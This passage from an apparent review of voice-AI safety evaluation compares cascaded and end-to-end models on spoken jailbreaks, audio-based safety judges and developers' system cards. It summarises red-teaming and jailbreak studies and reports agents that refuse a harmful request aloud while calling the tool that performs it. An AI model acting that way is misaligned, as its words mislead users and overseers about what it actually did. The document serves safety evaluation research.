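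*AHELM* comes closer to a fair comparison because all three of its cascades use GPT-4o and it also tests OpenAI's end-to-end GPT-4o Audio. The cascades refused 97.8% to 98.9% of a set of spoken jailbreaks, and the two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni 51.1%. The cascades' large advantage over Gemini and Qwen disappears when the end-to-end model comes from the same family as the model in the cascades.

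This does not prove that the designs are equally safe. The scores are consistent with a set of 180 prompts, so the best GPT-4o Audio result differs from the best cascades by a single prompt. When every system refuses nearly everything, the test is too easy to reveal a difference. *AHELM* suggests this is because the prompts come from a study that had successfully attacked GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have fixed that weakness since. GPT-4o Audio and the text version of GPT-4o may also differ in ways other than how they receive speech. Because *AHELM* counts refusals, many of Gemini's answers to the 46.7% of prompts it did not refuse may have been harmless.

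Comparing cascades with end-to-end models also helps show what a test measures. In *AHELM*, cascades scored highest at naming emotions in lines from *Friends*, which suggests that the words reveal the emotion, but they ranked in the lower half at detecting sarcasm. Safety researchers could make the same comparison. If a cascade fails on a supposedly acoustic jailbreak as often as an end-to-end model with the same backbone, the wording is probably causing the failures.

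Aloufi and colleagues say that their results validate their classification of systems by design, but the two models they tested belong to the same class, with continuous features and a text-trained backbone. The models also have different backbones and training, so the differences between them cannot show the effect of design. They tested no cascades, leaving those to future work. A model listed as end-to-end may also be run as a cascade in practice. For example, Ceccatelli and colleagues made Audio Flamingo 3 transcribe each request before answering it, because it otherwise described the recording instead of responding.

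### Conversations, interruptions and actions

*AHELM* gives each model one attempt at each prompt, whereas an attacker can repeat a request, rephrase it or work towards it over several turns. *RoleBreak* (2026) measures how long safety lasts in a role-playing conversation by recording the first turn at which a reply breaks a safety rule. If no reply does, the score is the length of the conversation. Scores therefore depend partly on when the researchers stop, because a model that would fail on turn 30 gets the full score in a 20-turn conversation. *RoleBreak* also varies a cascade's backbone from 2 to 27 billion parameters while keeping the recogniser and synthesiser the same, which shows the effect of the backbone.

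An agent that refuses a request aloud may still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested text agents and found that models sometimes declined a harmful request in their reply while calling the tool that carried it out. With instructions that encouraged tool use, this happened in 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals, or 79%, and in 7% of Claude's. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the rates to between 1% and 31%, depending on the model. Nobody has shown that voice agents do this equally often, but a grader who checks only what the agent says would miss it.

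Few tests of voice systems check what the agent did. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed work published up to October 2026. Of 91 evaluations, 13 checked a database or a record of the agent's actions. Only 2 of the 26 evaluations with several speakers did so. Of the 21 tool-use benchmarks, only 5 used real human speech. An AI assistant proposed many of the classifications and one author accepted them, so the exact counts are uncertain, but tests of these kinds are clearly scarce.

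Current benchmarks of live voice agents mostly test ability rather than safety. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer-service tasks with a simulated caller who could talk over them. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear speech and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. An agent that fails most ordinary tasks will probably fail many harmful ones too, so a low attack success rate in such a setting would again have to be compared with results on a matched set of harmless tasks.

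*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five live voice systems with a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o, using only real human speech with hesitations and self-corrections. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest but replied only 78% of the time. The cascade always replied, but took about 10 seconds. A safety test that counts silence as refusal, as *SpeechJBB* does, would count some of Gemini Live's failures to reply as refusals.

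Cascades can also fail to respond to the user, which ended some conversations in *EVA-Bench*. For five of the seven cascades, 52% to 68% of these failures came after a user turn of fewer than five words, often one that began with "yes" or "no", the words a spoken confirmation depends on.

Safety tests that use single recordings cannot show whether an agent stops an action when the user interrupts and says "stop". The agent may fall silent while a payment it has already started goes through. Negi and colleagues examined reports on three voice systems and found that none included a measurement of the task's state after an interruption. Users of one of these systems, NemotronLabs VoiceChat, could not interrupt it at all while a tool was running.

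### A design that would isolate the architecture

A fair test needs the same backbone and the same recordings in every condition. The simplest version has three conditions: the backbone receives the exact words as text, a recogniser's transcript of a recording, or the recording itself through an end-to-end model. The difference in results between the first two shows the effect of transcription errors. Billa's matched-backbone study compared the second and third conditions, but on ordinary tasks instead of harmful requests.

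Unlike the second arm, the third uses sound as input, and speech training has often changed its backbone's parameters. The model may refuse less because it receives sound, or because the training has weakened its refusals in every format. A fourth arm separates these causes by giving the transcript to the speech-trained backbone. The unsafe-answer rates in the table are invented to show how the comparison works.

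| Arm | Backbone | Input | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Original | Exact words | 10% |
| Cascade | Original | Transcript | 11% |
| Cascade after speech training | Speech-trained | Transcript | 15% |
| End-to-end | Speech-trained | Recording | 18% |

In this example, transcription errors add one point, speech training adds four and the sound itself adds three. A study that compared only the ordinary cascade with the end-to-end model would find a gap of seven points and might attribute all of it to the sound.

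Researchers could run this test now. Freeze-Omni would be a convenient choice because its developers left the backbone unchanged, so its two cascade arms would be identical. Outsiders can compare the last two arms on a closed model that accepts both text and audio, such as GPT-4o Audio, by sending it the transcript and the recording separately. Liao and colleagues seem to have made this comparison with Qwen2-Audio while testing their defence, and the direction of the difference varied between sets of jailbreaks. A convincing test would therefore need several kinds of attack as well as several models.

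The recordings should include human speakers with different accents, in quiet and in noise, and every harmful request should have a harmless counterpart. To measure understanding, researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation which of four similar requests it had received. They would then not have to infer understanding from a refusal, although a model might refuse this question too. All arms should have the same standing instructions and number of attempts.

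Because each request passes through every arm, researchers can compare the results request by request. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 14 get an unsafe answer only from the end-to-end model and 6 only from the cascade. McNemar's test, which Billa also used, ignores the requests on which the two agree and calculates

$$\frac{(14-6)^2}{14+6} = 3.2.$$

This value is below 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. With 500 requests and the same proportions, the value would be 16, which is strong evidence of a difference. Many spoken jailbreak studies use only 50 to 100 requests per model.

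An attacker would adapt the sound or wording of adversarial audio to each design, so testing every design on identical recordings is not a fair comparison. Researchers should instead give the attacker the same time, number of attempts and access to parameters for each design, and compare the best attack found against each.

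## Benchmark goals, grading and developers' own reports

Even a controlled comparison of cascaded and end-to-end models depends on which answers the researchers reward. Suppose they play a model a recording of a woman speaking angrily and ask for her gender and mood. On AIR-Bench or AudioBench, "female, angry" raises the model's score and a refusal does not. Someone testing for privacy risks might prefer the refusal.

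### Rewarding and refusing the same inference

He and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that open benchmarks rewarded some of the inferences that developers of closed models were testing their models to avoid. They worried that developers would train for the scores, and noted that Alibaba had included emotion recognition in Qwen2-Audio's training. This shows that the training and the benchmarks had a goal in common, but not that the benchmarks caused Alibaba to adopt it. In 2025, He and colleagues added MMAU and JASCO to their list of open benchmarks that focus on ability and often omit the safety tests that developers of closed models run.

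Benchmark goals and safety policies conflict directly for at least two traits, gender and emotion. He and colleagues write that OpenAI's safety policies prohibit inferring a speaker's identity, gender or emotional state, so a model that followed them would lose points for both traits on AIR-Bench and AudioBench. But whether inferring emotion is acceptable can depend on the setting. The EU's ban on emotion inference covers workplaces and schools but not video games, and a benchmark that supplies only a clip and a question doesn't specify the setting.

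These skills are useful. A deaf person reading live captions may need to know whether a colleague said "fine" warmly or with annoyance. A language tutor has to assess pronunciation and intonation. In care settings, responding to the words alone can be dangerous, as the crying caller in the tests by Bartelds and colleagues shows.

Companies with closed models now promote such skills too. Google promotes its voice model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as better at detecting pitch and emotion, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Amazon designed its voice model Nova Sonic to adapt its speech to the user's tone. The contrast between cautious companies and open benchmarks that reward inference is therefore less sharp than when He and colleagues drew it in 2024.

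One solution is to score the same skill differently in different settings. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about emotion, 50 for a captioning service and 50 for a job interview. A model that names every emotion correctly would get 100 points if the benchmark graded only accuracy, but 50 if the interview questions called for a refusal. A model that always refused would also get 50, so a model would have to take account of the setting to get full marks.

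Some benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 go beyond rewarding models for recognizing traits in a voice. VoxSafeBench tests whether a model responds more carefully to a child's voice, so it rewards acting on a trait rather than naming it. HearSay counts a correct guess about a speaker as a leak of private information. AHELM measures emotion recognition alongside fairness and safety. But LISTEN still gives credit simply for naming emotions, and AudioSafetyBench gives full credit only to a guard that can name a celebrity from their voice. Amazon reported an MMAU score for one of its models in December 2025, so the older ability benchmarks remain in use.

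He and colleagues also want benchmarks to test implicit inference, where a model uses a speaker's trait that nobody asked about. Refusal rates cannot measure this, so the test has to compare a model's answers to the same words spoken in different voices, as VIBE does.

### What a written reply leaves out

Most studies of spoken jailbreaks grade a written version of the model's reply. This works well for harmful content such as instructions for making a weapon, but it misses harm that comes from how the words are spoken, as when a model reads out a helpline number in a mocking voice or speaks flirtatiously to a child.

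The written version can also differ from what the user heard. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum, a developer using GPT-Realtime-2 describes the model speaking off-topic nonsense while the log showed a normal comparison of plans. A grader reading that log would have approved a reply the user never heard. The developer reports that this happened two or three times in about two weeks of testing, but one user's account is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

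One possible remedy is to have an audio language model listen to the conversation and grade it. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how well this works.

### Building 24,000 unsafe dialogues

Ivry and Watanabe started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns each. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote 40 unsafe replacements, covering eight categories at five levels of severity. The categories were hate, harassment, dangerous activities, deception, violence, sexual content, self-harm and a general category, and severity ranged from a barely noticeable hint to an explicit threat. A speech synthesiser then read each replacement in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each of which differs from its harmless original in one turn.

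Five people checked a sample of 160 dialogues. On average, they flagged 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues, including 90% at the mildest level and all at the top three levels. They also flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the task led them to look for problems.

False alarms like these matter a great deal when unsafe replies are rare. If 5% of a model's replies were unsafe and a grader made errors at the same rates, the share flagged would be

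$$0.05 \times 0.972 + 0.95 \times 0.153 \approx 0.19,$$

almost four times the true figure. A researcher who reports an attack success rate therefore needs to report the grader's false alarms as well as the unsafe replies it misses.

The models acting as judges gave each dialogue a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If $s_0$ is a judge's average score for the harmless dialogues and $s_i$ its average at severity $i$, then

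$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,5\}} (s_0 - s_i).$$

This is the drop in score at the severity level the judge detects least well. A negative value means the judge rated unsafe dialogues at that level as safer, on average, than the harmless ones. Severity ordering, which Ivry and Watanabe call specificity, is the share of the ten pairs of severity levels in which the more severe level gets the lower average score.

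Suppose a judge gives harmless dialogues an average score of 0.80 and the five severity levels average scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Its sensitivity is 0.08, the difference between the harmless score and the second level's score. Its severity ordering is 0.9, because only the first two levels are in the wrong order.

### Judging from text, audio or both

The table shows results for six audio language models when they received an exact transcript, the audio, or both. For each of the two measures, Ivry and Watanabe used whichever of five prompts had worked best on other dialogues.

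| Judge | Sensitivity: text | Audio | Both | Ordering: text | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

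Adding audio to an exact transcript did not clearly make any of the judges more sensitive. Only Qwen2-Audio changed by more than the margins of error, and it became less sensitive. The benchmark favours text to some extent, because GPT-4o expressed the harm in the words of the dialogues. Audio would have more chance to help in dialogues with harmless words and a threatening delivery.

MiniCPM-o's ordering score of 0 is worse than guessing, which would give about 0.5. It consistently gave higher scores to more severe dialogues, so it may have applied the scale in reverse. With Whisper's transcripts instead of exact ones, its ordering score from text rose to between 0.8 and 0.9. A judge whose scores can reverse after such a small change is unsafe to use without checking.

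Ivry and Watanabe also report a wider evaluation of three of these models and a text-only judge, Llama 3.1. The results differ greatly from those in the table, so the two sets should be read separately. For example, Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with both inputs is 0.231 in the wider evaluation and −0.114 in the table.

In the wider evaluation, Llama was the most sensitive judge, scoring 0.457 with exact transcripts. The most sensitive audio model, Audio Flamingo 3, scored 0.280 with the transcript, with or without audio, and 0.154 with audio alone. Unlike the other audio models, MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone.

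But a real grader rarely has an exact transcript. With transcripts from the large version of Whisper, Llama's sensitivity fell to 0.282, although Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that only a few words in a dialogue reveal the harm, so one error can remove the evidence. This may be only part of the explanation, because Llama's sensitivity was almost the same (0.288) with transcripts from the smaller version of Whisper, which made more than twice as many errors. Something common to both sets of transcripts, such as punctuation or how they divide the turns, may also have lowered sensitivity.

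Audio was more useful for ranking severity. Compared with text alone, using both inputs improved the ordering score in seven of the eight categories, from about 0.54 to 0.71 for hate and from 0.61 to 0.76 for deception. Audio also made Gemini less sensitive to transcript errors. With transcripts from the large Whisper model, Gemini's ordering score fell from 1.0 to 0.4 when it had only text, but to 0.8 when it also had the recording.

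Ivry and Watanabe tested whether the judges used anything besides the words by reversing the sound within 160-millisecond stretches of speech. This made the speech unintelligible but preserved its rhythm and changes in loudness. Some effects of delivery on the scores remained, so the judges were responding to how people spoke. Most of these effects were small, and most made the judgements slightly worse.

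### Position and prompts

A judge can score the same unsafe sentence differently depending on where it comes in the conversation. Ivry and Watanabe measured this position bias by subtracting a judge's sensitivity when the unsafe turn came first from its sensitivity when the turn came last. The average absolute difference was 0.310 for Llama, the most sensitive judge, making it one of the least consistent. For Qwen2-Audio, it was 0.029 with text alone and 0.294 with text and audio. A researcher using Qwen2-Audio with both inputs to study multi-turn jailbreaks could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model under test.

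Changing the wording of the judge's prompt also shifted sensitivity by up to 0.4 and severity ordering by up to 0.27, and the best prompt for one measure was usually not the best for the other. Two studies that use the same judge with different prompts may therefore report different attack success rates for identical replies.

Ivry and Watanabe say the main limits of their benchmark are that it uses synthetic speech, covers only English and tests one unsafe turn at a time. It also tests judges on conversations between two synthetic speakers, not on a voice assistant's replies to an attacker. For now, the results support grading the words from the most accurate text available, using audio as an additional check, and calibrating both against a sample of human judgements.

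### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

Developers face the same input and grading problems when they test their own models. For its 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI converted existing text tests to speech. Its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, read the prompts aloud to GPT-4o, and OpenAI scored only the text of the answers unless the sound itself needed checking. This let the company reuse its datasets and grading tools. OpenAI also reused material from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to check some safeguards with a variety of voices.

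OpenAI describes "anecdotal evidence" of weaker safety with poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes, in a passage of the card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. It saw similar declines when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. The main tests could not measure these declines because they used written prompts converted to clean synthetic speech, which leaves out all of these conditions.

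### Scores for GPT-Live

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live describes two sets of voice tests, one using real recordings from people who agreed to share their conversations and the other using synthetic speech based on OpenAI's safety policies. Both concentrate on cases that earlier voice models handled badly, so the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. This also favours the new model in comparisons with them, since its own typical failures did not shape the tests.

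On requests about illicit behaviour, the score rose from 0.74 for the previous model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1 with real prompts, and from 0.63 to 0.97 with synthetic ones. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 with synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 with real ones, though OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant. OpenAI also says that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which tend to be longer and more ambiguous and include persistent attempts to steer the model.

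OpenAI does not make clear whether GPT-Live received the recordings of the real prompts or only their transcripts. It writes that it transcribes the recordings, then generates the model's response and evaluates it. If the model received only transcripts, the test used real users' words but not their voices. For the synthetic set, OpenAI states that the model received audio.

Red teamers also tried altered audio, childlike voices and requests to identify speakers or their sensitive traits. They tested the models before any safety training and then in two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but gives no success rates, numbers of attempts or descriptions of the alterations. The card does not mention prompt injection through sound.

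### Google, Amazon and Alibaba

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives detailed capability results, including 95.9% on a test of spoken reasoning and 90.8% on a test of calling software tools. It also lists prohibited kinds of content and says that Google carried out safety evaluations and red teaming, but it gives no figures for them. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which Flash Live is based.

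Google also argues that Flash Live is unlikely to reach the company's thresholds for severe risks because a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach them. This is a fair argument about dangerous abilities, but it does not show that Flash Live refuses spoken requests as reliably. A less capable model can be easier to jailbreak, and refusals learned from text do not always carry over to speech.

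Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers models for translation and transcription, and likewise gives no safety figures. Google does publish some for other models. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports automated safety test results as changes from an earlier model. These findings do not extend to Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google launched in September 2026 (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*). Google has published a separate card for that generation.

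In its 2025 report on Nova Sonic, Amazon describes a wider range of speech tests than Google does. Amazon says it checks whether the model's words and tone are appropriate, whether its voice drifts from the approved one, and whether it treats speakers of different ages, genders and accents equally. It also says that red teamers used both text and speech. The report gives percentages for instruction-following and listeners' preferences, but none for these safety tests.

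In its December 2025 report on the Nova 2 models, Amazon says it adapted its automated red teaming to the new features of Sonic and Omni and hired outside firms to test the family's safeguards. The report gives Omni's average score on MMAU, 75.3%, but no rate of unsafe answers to spoken requests. Amazon tested three of the four models for severe risks, but not Sonic, the voice model. It publishes a separate service card for Nova 2 Sonic.

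| Document | Safety scores for spoken requests | Attacks using altered sound or voice | Prompt injection through sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Yes, by type of harm | Red teaming, no figures | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Nova Sonic, 2025 | Tests described, no figures | Speech red teaming, no figures | Not mentioned |
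| Nova 2, December 2025 | No | Adapted red teaming, no figures | Not mentioned |

None of these five documents gives a success rate for audio-specific jailbreaks or injected spoken commands. Outside researchers have published such rates for several commercial models, as Liu and colleagues did for Gemini 3 Pro.

Alibaba's report on Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to its current models. But Alibaba has published the parameters of several Qwen models, so outsiders can run attacks on them that they could not run on GPT-Live, such as the attack with optimised sound that Fang and colleagues ran on Qwen3-Omni.

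### Private tests and open ones

In 2025, He and colleagues complained that closed developers often did not release what others needed to repeat their safety tests on new models. In the five documents in the table, no developer announces the release of a spoken safety test. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figure of 0.97 for illicit behaviour or find out whether a Google or Amazon model would do better on the same prompts.

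Developers have reasons to keep some tests private. Recordings of real users contain personal information even after a company removes names. If harmful prompts become public, other developers can train on them, which raises scores without necessarily making a model safer. Attackers can also see which approaches the tests cover. These reasons are weaker for synthetic prompts. A company could publish some of them and keep the rest private to detect whether a model was trained on the published ones. Amazon has already published the 1,000 prompts it used to compare image generators.

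Open safety tests are less scarce than they were in 2024. Researchers can run benchmarks such as JALMBench and VoxSafeBench on any model they can access, including closed ones. However, they usually test models through the developer API, whose safeguards may differ from those in a consumer product. OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live without the external safeguards that are active for its users. To learn how much protection those safeguards add, outsiders would need results for the same attacks with and without them, along with the number of attempts and the grader's error rates.
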